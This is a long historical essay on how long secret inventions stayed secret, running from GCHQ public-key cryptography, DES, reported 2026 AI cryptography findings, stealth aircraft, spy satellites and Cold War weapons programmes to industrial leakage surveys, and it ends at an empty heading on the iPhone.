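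In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, Schneier (1998) argues instead that the British never understood what they had invented. An army can send keys down its chain of command, whereas businesses and private citizens often need to deal with strangers. Schneier goes too far in claiming that GCHQ did not see its invention as a way to manage keys, since that was the problem Ellis had been given. But he is probably right that the British did not think of digital signatures, which let anyone check who sent a message.

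Secrecy made the work harder. *Going to war over prime numbers* (Campbell, 1999) quotes a paper in which Williamson admitted that he had come to doubt the whole theory and needed help from someone who knew more number theory. An academic could have asked anyone in the world for that help. Secrecy also kept the idea from people on the same side. A leading American designer of equipment for verifying arms-control treaties first read about it in *Scientific American*, and by 1986 RSA was running inside American monitoring boxes around the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan.

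GCHQ also missed the chance to profit from its discoveries. Its managers had ruled out a patent because it would have meant publishing the details, and because they doubted that anyone could patent mathematics. When Diffie and Hellman applied for a patent in 1976, Williamson wanted to reveal GCHQ's work to block them, but his superiors overruled him. In 1996 the company that sold RSA products was bought for $200 million.

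### Doubts about the British account

GCHQ's claim to have made the discoveries first invites some suspicion, because it waited twenty years to announce them and offered its own typed-up papers as proof. Judith Field, who chaired the British Society for the History of Mathematics, told Campbell that the evidence was "thoroughly unsatisfactory". The papers existed only as web pages, and GCHQ would not produce the originals, so nobody could check whether it had altered the wording or the dates.

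Better evidence for GCHQ's claim has come out since. On 15 October 1976, Andrew Arenth of the NSA wrote a classified memo assessing the damage done by Diffie and Hellman's publication. He attributed the finite-field method to a top-secret paper that Williamson had written in 1974. Arenth was writing for colleagues, 21 years before GCHQ claimed anything in public, so he had little reason to invent an earlier British discovery. The memo supports Cocks less directly, because Williamson's paper lists Cocks's note of November 1973 among its references. GCHQ's director later published two of Ellis's papers from 1970, as The Aperiodical reported. Diffie, who had the most to lose, accepted the claim. A forger would also have been unlikely to invent Williamson's doubts about the theory.

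### The attack that IBM kept to itself

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in about 1974, and the US government adopted it in 1977 to protect sensitive but unclassified data. The whole algorithm was public, but the reasons for its design were kept secret because they would have revealed a method of attack called differential cryptanalysis.

DES scrambles a block of 64 bits in 16 rounds. Each round combines part of the message with part of the key using an operation called XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. The result then goes through eight look-up tables, called S-boxes, each of which turns six bits into four.

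In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker can get a machine to encrypt any message but does not know its key. The attacker encrypts two messages that differ in a chosen way and tracks that difference through the encryption. Suppose two corresponding pieces of the messages are 0110 and 0011, which differ by 0101, and the matching piece of the key is 1010. XORing each piece with the key gives 1100 and 1001, which still differ by 0101 because the key cancels out.

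The S-boxes do change the difference, but unevenly. For one of them, when two inputs differ by 110100, only eight of the 16 possible output differences occur, and one of these occurs for eight of the 32 possible input pairs. An attacker can string together likely changes from round to round to predict a difference between the two final outputs. Most pairs will not show the predicted difference, but when one does, the steps in between probably went as predicted too, which gives the attacker some information about the key.

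The defence is to make every step of such a prediction unlikely. IBM's designers required that no more than eight of the 32 pairs in any S-box could produce the same output difference, so an attacker has at most a one in four chance of predicting the output difference of each S-box affected. They also arranged the wiring so that a difference quickly spreads to many S-boxes. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, the Israeli cryptographers who developed the attack in public, estimated that breaking DES this way would take about $1.6 \times 10^{14}$ chosen messages, all encrypted on the target's own machine, which is far too many to be practical.

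Coppersmith (1994), a member of the IBM team that designed DES, gave IBM's account in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. The team knew of differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and called it the "T attack". After discussions with the NSA, the team kept the technique secret because it worked against many other ciphers and publishing it would have given up a US advantage over other countries. Biham and Shamir began their work in 1988, and Sean Murphy was the first to publish the method, in 1990. The lead was therefore at least 14 years, several times longer than GCHQ's, and it may have been longer because nobody has said when the NSA first knew of the technique.

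Outsiders noticed that IBM was hiding something. *Data Encryption Standard*, a history by the US standards agency NIST, reports that IBM's Walter Tuchman said at a public workshop in 1976 that he had changed the S-boxes to meet a security requirement he had not known about before. Some critics concluded that the NSA had weakened the cipher or built in a trap door. They were right that there was a secret, but the change had strengthened the cipher. Other researchers recovered several of the design rules from the published tables, though the rules alone evidently did not lead them to the attack.

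Once differential cryptanalysis became public in 1990, it was clear that DES, a cipher from the mid-1970s, resisted the attack remarkably well, so its designers had probably known about it. Coppersmith's account is also easier to check than GCHQ's, because the government had published the specifications of DES in 1975 and nobody could alter them afterwards.

One likely reason this secret gave a longer lead than public-key cryptography did is that few people outside government were trying to break serious ciphers in the 1970s. NIST credits DES with changing that by giving academics a cipher worth attacking. Outsiders learned the technique by working on DES, which IBM and the NSA had helped make public.

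### What AI companies found in 2026

Williamson remarked in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (1974) that his system was safe only as long as nobody discovered a good algorithm for breaking it, and that the same must be true of any other system. AI systems are now finding such algorithms, and the systems' owners have to decide what to publish.

At first they published quite freely. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used shared-key cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. In September an Anthropic engineer used the company's model Claude to help break an 896-bit RSA challenge, which took about ten days and thousands of chips.

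The next result leaked before Anthropic was ready. It concerned lattice-based cryptography, which relies on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two of the US standards meant to withstand future quantum computers use it. Anthropic shared its findings privately in November, according to *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026), and researchers heard about them after a workshop at MIT in the middle of the month. On 29 November an organiser of the workshop changed the name of a session from "Understanding the Anthropic results" to "Discussion", which drew more attention to it, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. By then, many people on social media were claiming that an AI company had broken RSA. Elon Musk said he had heard this too, and Germany's cybersecurity agency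 looked into the claim.

Anthropic did have a result, but it was not the one rumoured. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) gave the details on 30 November, shortly before Anthropic released four papers. One contains a new quantum attack on lattice problems, and the other three support the security of lattice systems. A panel of cryptographers who had seen the work in advance called the attack "galactic", meaning better in theory but needing far too much computation to run. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reported that the attack would take more than $2^{1000}$ operations even against the weakest version of the standards. The secret lasted at most a few weeks after Anthropic began sharing it.

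Two days later the NSA announced that AI companies had also made discoveries affecting cryptography already in use. On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that these discoveries were new, valid and separate from the lattice papers. He would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). His agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Some companies also knew. The chief executive of Cloudflare, which handles a large share of internet traffic, said he had been briefed and it was "a big deal", according to LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists*.

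On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI acknowledged in a joint statement that they had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates.

This is partial disclosure. Outsiders know that the weaknesses exist, who found them and how urgently the finders want everyone to change systems. The two companies plan to move their own systems to the new post-quantum standards by mid-2027, instead of over several years. Those standards replace RSA and the descendants of Williamson's key exchange, and the companies say that the replacements do not share the weaknesses. The weaknesses are therefore probably in the older public-key systems, although no official has named those systems.

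Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, notes that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had already written that AI companies were almost certainly holding unpublished "bombshells", some of which would break codes now in use. Zvi thinks misreadings of Aaronson started much of the false talk about RSA.

It is too early to say how long a lead Anthropic and OpenAI have. They have not said whether they found the same weaknesses, or which company was first. The NSA reportedly asked both to suspend their cryptography research, according to AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies defended continuing it in their statement, arguing that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

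## How long did secret weapons and spy systems stay secret?

A cipher can stay secret for decades, but an aircraft is harder to keep secret because thousands of people have to build it and someone has to fly it. The best-documented attempt is the American stealth programme, which developed techniques to make aircraft very hard to detect by radar. By January 1991, when F-117 stealth fighters bombed Baghdad and Iraq's air defences could not find them, the Soviet Union had known about the programme for about sixteen years.

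### Where stealth came from

Radar sends out radio waves and detects the echoes. The strength of an object's echo depends on its radar cross-section, which engineers express as an area. *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* (Westwick, 2021) reports that the US Air Force began paying universities, notably Michigan and Ohio State, in the 1950s to study how objects scatter radar waves. Physicists started with plates, cylinders and cones. The first practical use of this research, in the 1960s, was on missile warheads re-entering the atmosphere. The aircraft maker Northrop hired its own radar physicists in the same decade. The military paid for all this because it believed radar was important in general, and it did not expect a breakthrough on the scale of stealth.

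An important piece of the theory came from Moscow, where Pyotr Ufimtsev joined the Soviet Defence Ministry's main radar institute in 1954. His task was to work out how complicated bodies such as rockets and aircraft scatter radar waves. The standard method treated each point on a metal surface as part of a flat mirror, which works for smooth surfaces but fails at sharp edges, where extra electric currents flow. Ufimtsev reasoned that the current near an edge must be almost the same as on a simple wedge, for which physicists had known the exact solution since 1896. He added the part of that solution that the standard method left out. Ufimtsev (2018), in *50 Лет Физической Теории Дифракции (ФТД)*, reports that the old method could predict an echo 1,000 times too weak, whereas his own agreed fairly well with experiments.

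Ufimtsev published the idea in a Soviet physics journal in 1957 and in a book in 1962. The US Air Force translated the book in 1971. According to From Balloons to Drones' *#BookReview*, Northrop's engineers had requested the translation. Northrop's rival Lockheed used the work too. Richelson (2013) quotes Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's secret development unit, the Skunk Works, calling it "the Rosetta Stone breakthrough for stealth technology". Richelson adds that the Soviet air force neither classified the work nor used it. But the Soviet military did make some use of it, since Ufimtsev's institute calculated the radar echoes of ballistic missiles with it.

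The American programme began in 1974, when the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, and the Air Force set out to cut the distance at which Soviet radars could detect an aircraft to a tenth. This is much harder than it sounds. A radar pulse spreads out on its way to the target, so the power reaching the target falls with the square of the distance $R$. The echo spreads out in the same way on its return. The power that gets back to the radar is therefore proportional to $\sigma / R^4$, where $\sigma$ is the radar cross-section. If the radar needs a certain minimum power to notice anything, the greatest distance at which it can detect the target is

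$$R_{\max} = C\,\sigma^{1/4},$$

where $C$ depends on the radar. Dividing $R_{\max}$ by 10 means dividing $\sigma$ by $10^4$, or 10,000. A radar that can detect an aircraft of 10 square metres at 200 kilometres would then not notice it until it was 20 kilometres away, with a cross-section of 0.001 square metres. If the designers managed only a tenfold reduction in cross-section, the radar would still pick up the aircraft at 112 kilometres.

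Secrecy nearly kept Lockheed, the eventual winner, out of the competition. DARPA approached five companies but not Lockheed, because it did not know that Lockheed had already worked on reducing the radar echo of the A-12, a secret CIA spy plane. According to DARPA's *Stealth*, the CIA allowed Lockheed to tell DARPA's director about the A-12, and he let the company join the study on a $1 contract. Lockheed's computer program for predicting radar echoes could not handle curved surfaces, so its engineers designed an aircraft with flat panels. Computers had to help fly it because the shape was aerodynamically unstable. The prototype, Have Blue, first flew in late 1977, and the F-117 followed in 1981.

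### What leaked and what did not

Parts of the research behind stealth had never been classified. The programme itself began at the lowest level of secrecy, and the Pentagon did not move it to the highest until 1976. By then it was too late to hide that the programme existed. Westwick says the Soviets knew about stealth by 1975, within a year of the first concept studies, from reading American trade magazines such as *Aviation Week*. They therefore knew of the project about two years before the first prototype flew, which makes the time to disclosure negative.

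The American public took longer to find out, partly because a journalist held back a story. In June 1978 Benjamin Schemmer, the editor of *Armed Forces Journal*, wrote a fairly detailed article from unclassified sources, then withheld it at the Pentagon's request. In August 1980 *Aviation Week*, the *Washington Post* and ABC television reported on a stealth bomber. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Conclusion on 'Stealth' disclosure*, ABC broadcast its story on the evening of the same day that officials had told a congressional committee that "absolute secrecy" was essential.

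On 22 August, Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced that the United States could build aircraft that existing air defences could not intercept. It was an election year, and his opponents accused him of giving away a secret to help President Carter. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stealth* reports Brown's reply that he was only acknowledging what had already leaked, and that this would create a "firebreak" around the technical details. The Press' *U.S. tests first 'invisible' plane* (1980) reported that Elmo Zumwalt, a retired head of the US Navy, said the disclosure had given the Soviet Union at least a five-year head start in responding. That is hard to believe if the Soviets had known of the programme since 1975, but they may have learned from Brown that the technology worked, which would have helped them decide whether to spend billions on a response.

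Brown's firebreak held quite well for the F-117 itself. The Pentagon did not confirm that the aircraft existed until November 1988, seven years after its first flight and five years after it entered service. The Pentagon did not tell even the British government until late 1985. The aircraft flew at night from a remote base in Nevada. Two crashed before the announcement, killing their pilots.

The size and cost of the fleet leaked sooner. In 1986 *What You Don't See Is What You Get*, an article in the *Washington Post*, said that the defence budget concealed at least 50 Lockheed strike fighters at about $40–50 million each. Lockheed eventually built 59, at $42.6 million each according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Skunk Works Fielded Stealth*. The *Post* had published a roughly correct cost two years before the government admitted the aircraft existed.

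The fighter's shape stayed secret until the announcement. Outsiders called the plane the "F-19", and a toy company sold a model of it that the company said was 80% accurate. *Time* noted that the model sold well among Lockheed workers who had helped build the real aircraft. The model had smooth curves, but the real aircraft was made up of flat facets. Even American intelligence analysts seem not to have known the real shape. In August 1985 they illustrated a Top Secret estimate of Soviet reactions to stealth with a drawing from *Aviation Week*. Richelson says the drawing was far from accurate.

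Outsiders also had difficulty judging how well stealth worked. Published figures for the radar cross-section of the later B-2 bomber ranged from 5 square metres to one millionth of a square metre. By the fourth-root rule, a radar could detect the bomber from 47 times as far away if the largest figure were correct than if the smallest were. Some of the confusion may have been deliberate. In March 1986 *Aviation Week* reported that the Pentagon and the CIA were spreading disinformation about 15 to 20 programmes, including stealth, according to Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986).

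This secrecy does not explain why the United States stayed ahead for so long. The CIA's *Soviet Work on Radar Cross Section Reduction* (1984) stated with certainty that the Soviet Union had had no stealth programme in the 1970s, even though its open literature showed that Soviet scientists understood the theory about as well as the Americans did. The agency expected the Soviets to cut the forward radar cross-sections of some existing aircraft and cruise missiles tenfold, but radar would still detect them at more than half the former range. In 1988 it thought the Soviets might be building a stealth prototype, according to The National Interest's *Desperate for Intel, the Soviets Carefully Read One Western Reporter*. But Russia did not fly a stealth combat aircraft until 2010, 32 years after Have Blue, and China followed in 2011.

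Manufacturing difficulty is probably a large part of the explanation. The panels had to fit together with unprecedented precision, and the radar-absorbing materials changed with temperature, pressure and humidity. Kelly Johnson, who founded the Skunk Works, said the Soviets could not have copied an earlier spy plane, the SR-71, even from the blueprints, because they could not cut, shape and weld titanium well enough. The collapse of the Soviet Union also set the Russian work back by years.

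### The price of hiding an aircraft

Security added perhaps 15% to the cost of the B-2, according to Westwick. Investigating one employee for a high-level clearance could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take months, during which the company paid someone who could not yet work on the project. Classification also separated the B-2's designers from the people building it. In the Los Angeles Times' *Debut of Secret Plane*, a Northrop toolmaker said he had tried to work out the aircraft's shape from the templates and must have guessed a hundred different designs. Secrecy could also discourage the use of a finished weapon. The Air Force nearly used the F-117 against Libya in 1986, but Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger was reluctant to reveal it.

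Westwick also finds that secrecy had benefits. Lockheed got from contract to first flight in 20 months with Have Blue and 31 with the F-117, partly because it had few auditors to satisfy. Congress could not hold hearings on a budget that most of its members knew nothing about. It is less clear that secrecy improved management. When the Pentagon revealed the F-117, officers presented it as a model of efficient procurement, but secrecy had also hidden the financial, performance and schedule problems that Air & Space Forces Magazine later reported.

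Some leaks helped the United States. A weapon can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. Soviet theorists who read about stealth decided it was part of a revolution in warfare, and American analysts who read those theorists then took their own country's technology more seriously.

### Spy satellites, mind control and the case for hiding things from the boss

Stealth's freedom from auditors resembles the mechanism in Joseph and Poznansky's model of secret innovation. In their model, a researcher and a manager both want useful inventions, but testing or deploying a strange idea can cause political trouble. Whoever makes a decision bears the full trouble it causes, while the other person bears only a share.

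Suppose a pilot study would involve 15 units of trouble and has a one in five chance of convincing the manager that the device works. If it does, the device is worth 100 units to each of them, and deploying it involves another 40 units of trouble. The person who didn't make a decision bears a quarter of the trouble it causes.

1. In an open agency the manager has to approve the pilot study. He can expect to gain $0.2 \times (100 - 40) = 12$ from it, less than the 15 it costs him, so he refuses.
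2. In a secretive agency the researcher can go ahead without asking. She pays the 15 herself but would bear only 10 of the 40 for deployment, so she expects to gain $0.2 \times (100 - 10) = 18$. She runs the study.
3. If the results are good, she shows them to the manager. The study is over, and he only has to compare 100 with 40. He approves.
4. A manager who suspects that something is going on does better not to look. If he finds the study he will have to stop it or take responsibility for it. If he stays ignorant he bears a quarter of its cost, and can expect $12 - 3.75 = 8.25$.

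In general, secrecy makes the difference when

$$\lambda (V - c) < k < \lambda (V - xc),$$

where $\lambda$ is the chance that the study convinces the manager, $V$ the value of the device if it does, $k$ the cost of the study, $c$ the cost of deployment and $x$ the share borne by the person who did not decide. The researcher and the manager can have exactly the same preferences and she will still hide the work from him.

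Secretive agencies should therefore abandon a larger share of their ideas than open agencies do, because they test ideas that an open agency would never try. They should also produce some radical successes and some scandals.

The scandal in the paper is MKULTRA, the CIA's search for mind control, which the public learned of in the 1970s. In April 1953 the agency's director, Allen Dulles, put the chemist Sidney Gottlieb in charge, with $300,000 exempt from the usual financial controls. Gottlieb's staff gave LSD to people without their knowledge, including men whom prostitutes had lured to a CIA safe house in San Francisco. An army employee, Frank Olson, reportedly jumped to his death from a hotel window in the weeks after being drugged. Dulles criticised Gottlieb's judgement in a letter but did not investigate the rest of the programme. After nearly a decade Gottlieb concluded that the drugs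 were too unpredictable to be useful, and he later destroyed the files.

Secrecy succeeded with CORONA, the first American reconnaissance satellite. It began as a classified Air Force project that was reported to Congress. Donald Quarles, the secretary of the Air Force, would not allow even a mock-up without his approval. No one had yet put a satellite into orbit, and he was under pressure to cut defence spending. The officers in charge then devised a plan called Second Story, in which the Air Force would publicly cancel the satellite and the CIA would secretly revive it. President Eisenhower apparently approved the CIA version in a note on the back of an envelope.

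Joseph and Poznansky treat this almost as an experiment, because the open organisation rejected the idea and the secret one built it. But the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, between the rejection and the approval, and this changed American minds about satellites. They acknowledge this and treat the period after Sputnik as a separate case. CORONA also fits the model only loosely, since the most senior manager knew about the project and approved it, and no researcher had first run a pilot study without managers' knowledge.

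The evidence on MKULTRA also has gaps, since Gottlieb never explained why he kept the details from his superiors and his motive has to be inferred. Both cases were chosen to illustrate the theory, so they can show that the mechanism is possible, but testing the prediction about abandoned ideas would require a count of secret and open projects, including those that failed without public notice.

Stealth fits the model poorly in one respect. The Pentagon's research director had openly invited radical proposals, and the first studies came before the programme became highly classified. At one point the managers of the Skunk Works, a Lockheed unit famous for its secrecy, thought the project too risky and refused to pay for a key experiment, so a manager from the company's ordinary aircraft division found the money.

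CORONA was not much of a secret from the Soviet Union. It returned its first film in August 1960, under the cover of a scientific series called Discoverer. In 1962 Soviet diplomats at the United Nations tried to have spying from space banned. A Soviet spy satellite reached orbit that April, about 20 months behind the Americans. The US government did not admit to photographing other countries from space until 1978, and it declassified CORONA in 1995.

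### Nerve agents

Germany kept its nerve agents secret much more successfully. In December 1936 Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at IG Farben, was looking for insecticides when he made the first one, tabun. Nerve agents block an enzyme that muscles need to relax, and a small dose can stop a person's breathing. Schrader noticed the effects on himself after a tiny spill. German firms had to report discoveries of military value, so the army soon learned of tabun and classified his patent. In 1938 he found sarin, which is even more poisonous. From 1942 a factory at Dyhernfurth in Silesia made about 12,000 tonnes of tabun.

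The Allies had no nerve agent of comparable strength and did not know that Germany was producing one. In 1943 a German chemist captured in Tunisia described the new agent to British interrogators, including its effect on the pupils, but British chemical-weapons experts did not follow up the warning. They found out what tabun was in April 1945, when they examined captured shells, so the secret had lasted more than eight years.

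The underlying chemistry was less secret. In 1932 two chemists in Berlin published a paper on related compounds and mentioned their unpleasant effects on breathing and eyesight. During the war, chemists in Cambridge independently studied weaker members of the same family. The Allies were therefore fairly close to the discovery.

Germany kept its nerve agents secret from the Allies but gained little from its lead, because it did not know it was ahead. After the war, Otto Ambros, an IG Farben director, said he had told Hitler in 1943 that the Allies probably had nerve agents too, since the basic chemistry had been published. Historians disagree about how much this warning mattered, and Hitler had other reasons to fear a gas war, including Allied air power.

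### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The largest of these secrets was probably the Soviet germ weapons programme. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling such weapons. The following year it set up Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation that developed them. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later wrote that Biopreparat had more than 30,000 employees at its peak and that about 60,000 people worked on the whole programme, including the military laboratories. That is nearly half the workforce of the Manhattan Project, and the programme stayed secret for much longer.

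Western governments had some grounds for suspicion. Satellites photographed unusual buildings in the 1970s. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Émigré newspapers reported an accident within months, and in March 1980 the US government publicly asked for an explanation. The Soviet government replied that people had eaten infected meat. Some leading American scientists found this plausible, and the argument continued until after the Soviet Union collapsed.

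In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described an organisation far bigger than Western intelligence had imagined. Alibek defected in 1992 and confirmed his account. The Soviet Union's main rivals had suspected for years that a programme existed, but they didn't learn its scale until 16 years after Biopreparat was founded.

The cover was good because a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons. The Soviet Union also had no free press to report what 60,000 workers let slip, and outsiders could not visit the sites. The government had an unusually strong reason to keep the programme secret, because it broke a treaty. It could not announce the weapon to impress an enemy, as Brown had done with stealth.

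### The V-2 rocket

Germany had hidden tabun well, but it failed to hide the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile. The V-2 was 14 metres tall, and its engineers could test it only by launching it. It first flew successfully on 3 October 1942, from Peenemünde on the Baltic coast. That December, London received a report of a large rocket from a Danish engineer who had overheard a conversation in Berlin. In March 1943 British eavesdroppers heard two captured German generals talking about rockets, and in June an aircraft photographed a rocket at Peenemünde. British bombers attacked the site in August, more than a year before Germany fired a V-2 at London.

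Test flights revealed more. In June 1944 one rocket crashed in Sweden, which handed the wreckage over to the British, and the Polish resistance recovered parts of another. Even so, British experts argued for months about whether such a rocket was possible. Churchill's scientific adviser doubted it, and early estimates of the warhead's weight were several times too high.

British intelligence knew about the V-2 a year before the first rockets hit London on 8 September 1944, but this did not stop the attacks, because nothing could shoot the rockets down. The British government kept the rockets secret from the public, and rumours spread that gas mains were exploding. Churchill confirmed the attacks on 10 November, two days after Germany had announced them.

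## How quickly do companies' inventions become known to rivals?

A government can build a weapon that no outsider handles and jail people who talk about it, but a company usually has to sell what it invents, and its engineers can leave for a competitor. In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published the first systematic study of how quickly industrial secrets reach rival firms, and found that it took roughly a year to a year and a half.

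Mansfield randomly sampled 100 American firms, all heavily engaged in research, from thirteen manufacturing industries. On average, rivals learned of a firm's decision to develop a major new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. Once the product or process existed, rivals generally found out in detail what it was and how it worked within about a year. Information leaked more slowly about processes than about products, particularly in the chemical industry.

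If a product takes three years to develop, rivals typically hear about the project before it is half finished. The time to disclosure is then negative, as it was for stealth.

*Information Leakage, Imitation, and the Patent System* (Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen, 2021) uses a 2014 survey of small and medium-sized firms in Flanders, which included similar questions. Leaks again took about 15 months on average, despite the spread of the internet, but that figure comes from only 82 firms. Of the 423 firms in the main sample, 65% said that important research decisions had leaked to competitors, but most could not say how long it had taken. In trial interviews, managers could easily say whether there had been a leak but found it hard to date even roughly.

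Surveys like these are limited because firms do not know what their rivals know. A manager may discover a leak only when a competitor launches something similar, long after the competitor heard the news, so the true times could be shorter. On the other hand, the Flemish average leaves out the 35% of firms that reported no leak, and some of those will have kept their secrets. A manager may also blame a leak when the rival had the same idea independently. Both surveys asked about important but ordinary projects, and a firm that believed it had something on the scale of the transistor would presumably guard it better.

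### Knowing about a product and being able to make it

A company that hears about a competitor's project still needs time and money to develop an equivalent. *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, by Mansfield, describes a study of 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. Imitating a product took about 70% as long as developing the original and cost about 65% as much. For roughly one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original development, often because the innovator had practical know-how that wasn't in any patent. Even so, competitors had imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

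Together, these averages give a rough idea of how much an early leak could matter. Suppose a firm needs 36 months to develop a product and a rival needs 70% of that, or about 25 months, to imitate it. A rival that starts on the day of the launch will be 25 months behind. If it hears of the project in month 15 and starts at once, it will finish in month 40, only four months behind. The real effect is probably smaller, since a rival that knows only that a project exists has no finished product to copy. But in the Flemish data, firms whose research decisions had leaked were about 17 percentage points more likely to report that someone had imitated their products or processes.

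Delays are longer when measured by citations. James Adams, Roger Clemmons and Paula Stephan, in *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* (2006), measured how long it took for one company's scientific papers to be cited in another company's papers. The most common lag was 3.3 years. The same method gave 4.8 years for patents.

This does not contradict Mansfield, because a citation lag starts when the paper or patent is already public and ends only when another firm has read it, built on it and published the result. Citation lags are therefore better evidence of how long companies take to build on an idea than of how long they take to hear about it. A firm can also know all about a competitor's project and never cite it.

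### How the information gets out

In a survey by Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), 650 research managers in 130 lines of business rated various methods of learning about a rival's technology from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective).

| Method | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Doing independent research | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Licensing the technology | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Taking the product apart | 4.1 | 4.8 |
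| Publications and technical meetings | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Hiring the rival's researchers | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Reading patents | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Talking to the rival's employees | 3.6 | 3.6 |

On average, managers rated independent research highest, and security at the other firm cannot prevent it. Ratings differed greatly between industries. In about a third of them, managers thought hiring a rival's researchers was the best way to learn about new processes, with talking to its staff close behind.

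Inventors have to describe an invention to patent it, but most patent offices now publish an application 18 months after filing, by which time many rivals will have heard of the project. Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen found that firms with more outside consultants working on their premises were more likely to report leaks, while firms with more patents for their size were not.

Engineers also share a lot of technical knowledge with other firms on purpose. Von Hippel (1988), in *Cooperation Between Rivals*, interviewed managers at eleven American steel minimills, which make steel by melting scrap. Ten of the firms routinely traded know-how with other producers, sometimes including direct competitors. Typically, an engineer with a problem would ring someone he had met at a conference who worked at another firm. The second engineer would refuse if the answer was vital to his own company, but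 otherwise he would help and expect a favour in return. Some firms trained competitors' workers for free, or sent their own people to help set up unfamiliar equipment.

Minimills would have found it hard to keep visible equipment secret even without this trading. Equipment suppliers' salesmen and repairmen went from plant to plant, quickly noticed any modification and told others about it. Customers asked for tours to check quality and could ask about anything new they saw.

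A firm could still keep a secret if it tried. For several years, one generally open company was the only minimill able to roll a particular shape of steel, which earned it an extra $140 a ton. (A typical minimill spent about $284 to make a ton of wire rod in 1981.) It lost the secret when its production staff explained the method to a competitor at a trade association meeting, which infuriated its sales department. The eleventh firm, Quanex, allowed no plant visits and traded with nobody. Von Hippel had included Quanex because other managers named it as an exception, so the finding that ten out of eleven firms traded may understate how common trading was among minimills. But minimills may be unusual. In von Hippel's pilot interviews, know-how trading seemed widespread among aerospace firms and rare or absent among makers of powdered-metal parts.

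Giving know-how to a competitor need not cost much while most of the industry still uses an older method. Bessen and Nuvolari, in *Diffusing new technology without dissipating rents*, explain this with a simple model. Suppose making one unit of a product costs 10 in running costs with the old technology. With the new one it costs 6, plus 1 for equipment. If the new plants cannot yet supply the whole market, some old plants stay open and the price stays at about 10. Each new plant then earns

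$$10 - 6 - 1 = 3$$

more per unit than a normal return, and goes on doing so if the owner teaches a neighbour the method. The extra profit disappears only when the new plants can supply everyone. In three nineteenth-century episodes of knowledge sharing, firms with the new technology kept earning high profits for a decade or more. An advantage can therefore last well beyond the secret.

### Secrecy compared with patents

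Levin and colleagues also asked how well different methods protected the advantage from an invention. For new processes, secrecy scored 4.3 out of 7 and patents 3.5. For new products, secrecy scored 3.6 and patents 4.3. Being first scored higher than either, with 5.1 for processes and 5.4 for products.

Processes are easier to hide than products because they can stay inside the factory. A company wants people to buy its new product and know why it is better, and any competitor can buy one and take it apart. Process patents are also harder to enforce, since the owner cannot easily see what happens in someone else's plant.

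*Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000), a survey of 1,478 American industrial laboratories, found that secrecy had become much more important by 1994. It compared large firms in 33 industries with the same industries in the earlier survey. Between 1983 and 1994, the number of industries in which secrecy ranked first or second as a way to protect products rose from zero to 24. For processes, the number rose from 12 to 31.

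The two surveys used different wording, which might explain some of the change. But laboratories in Japan answered the same questions as the Americans at about the same time and rated secrecy the least effective of the main methods, so the new wording did not automatically favour secrecy. American firms had also become more worried about how much a patent reveals. One chemical company executive asked, "Will a patent teach our competitors and give the shop away?"

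These ratings are compatible with Mansfield's finding that information leaks quickly, because a secret that lasts only a year can still be worth having. A firm may use secrecy only until the launch and then rely on patents, marketing and its head start, or it may patent some parts of an invention and hide others.

### The transistor

On 16 December 1947 John Bardeen and Walter Brattain, physicists at Bell Telephone Laboratories, got a small piece of germanium with two gold contacts to amplify an electrical signal. This was the first transistor, and a week later they demonstrated it to the laboratory's managers. Bell Labs, which belonged to the American telephone company AT&T, kept it secret for six months while its scientists studied how it worked and its lawyers prepared patent applications. In June 1948 it briefed the armed forces, who might have classified the transistor but did not. It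 showed the transistor to the press on 30 June, and the *New York Times* mentioned it at the end of a column of radio news.

Bell Labs had therefore kept the transistor completely secret for about six and a half months. After that, it made little attempt to prolong its lead by hiding the technology. AT&T had good reason to share the invention, because it had been facing an antitrust suit since January 1949. In April 1952 Bell Labs taught representatives of about 40 companies how to make transistors and took them to a factory. Each company had paid a $25,000 advance on royalties.

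Employees who changed jobs spread the remaining know-how. Gordon Teal, who had worked out how to grow the pure crystals that good transistors need, left Bell Labs for Texas Instruments at the end of 1952. In 1954 Texas Instruments became the first company to sell silicon transistors, ahead of Bell Labs, which had invented the transistor.

### The iPhone

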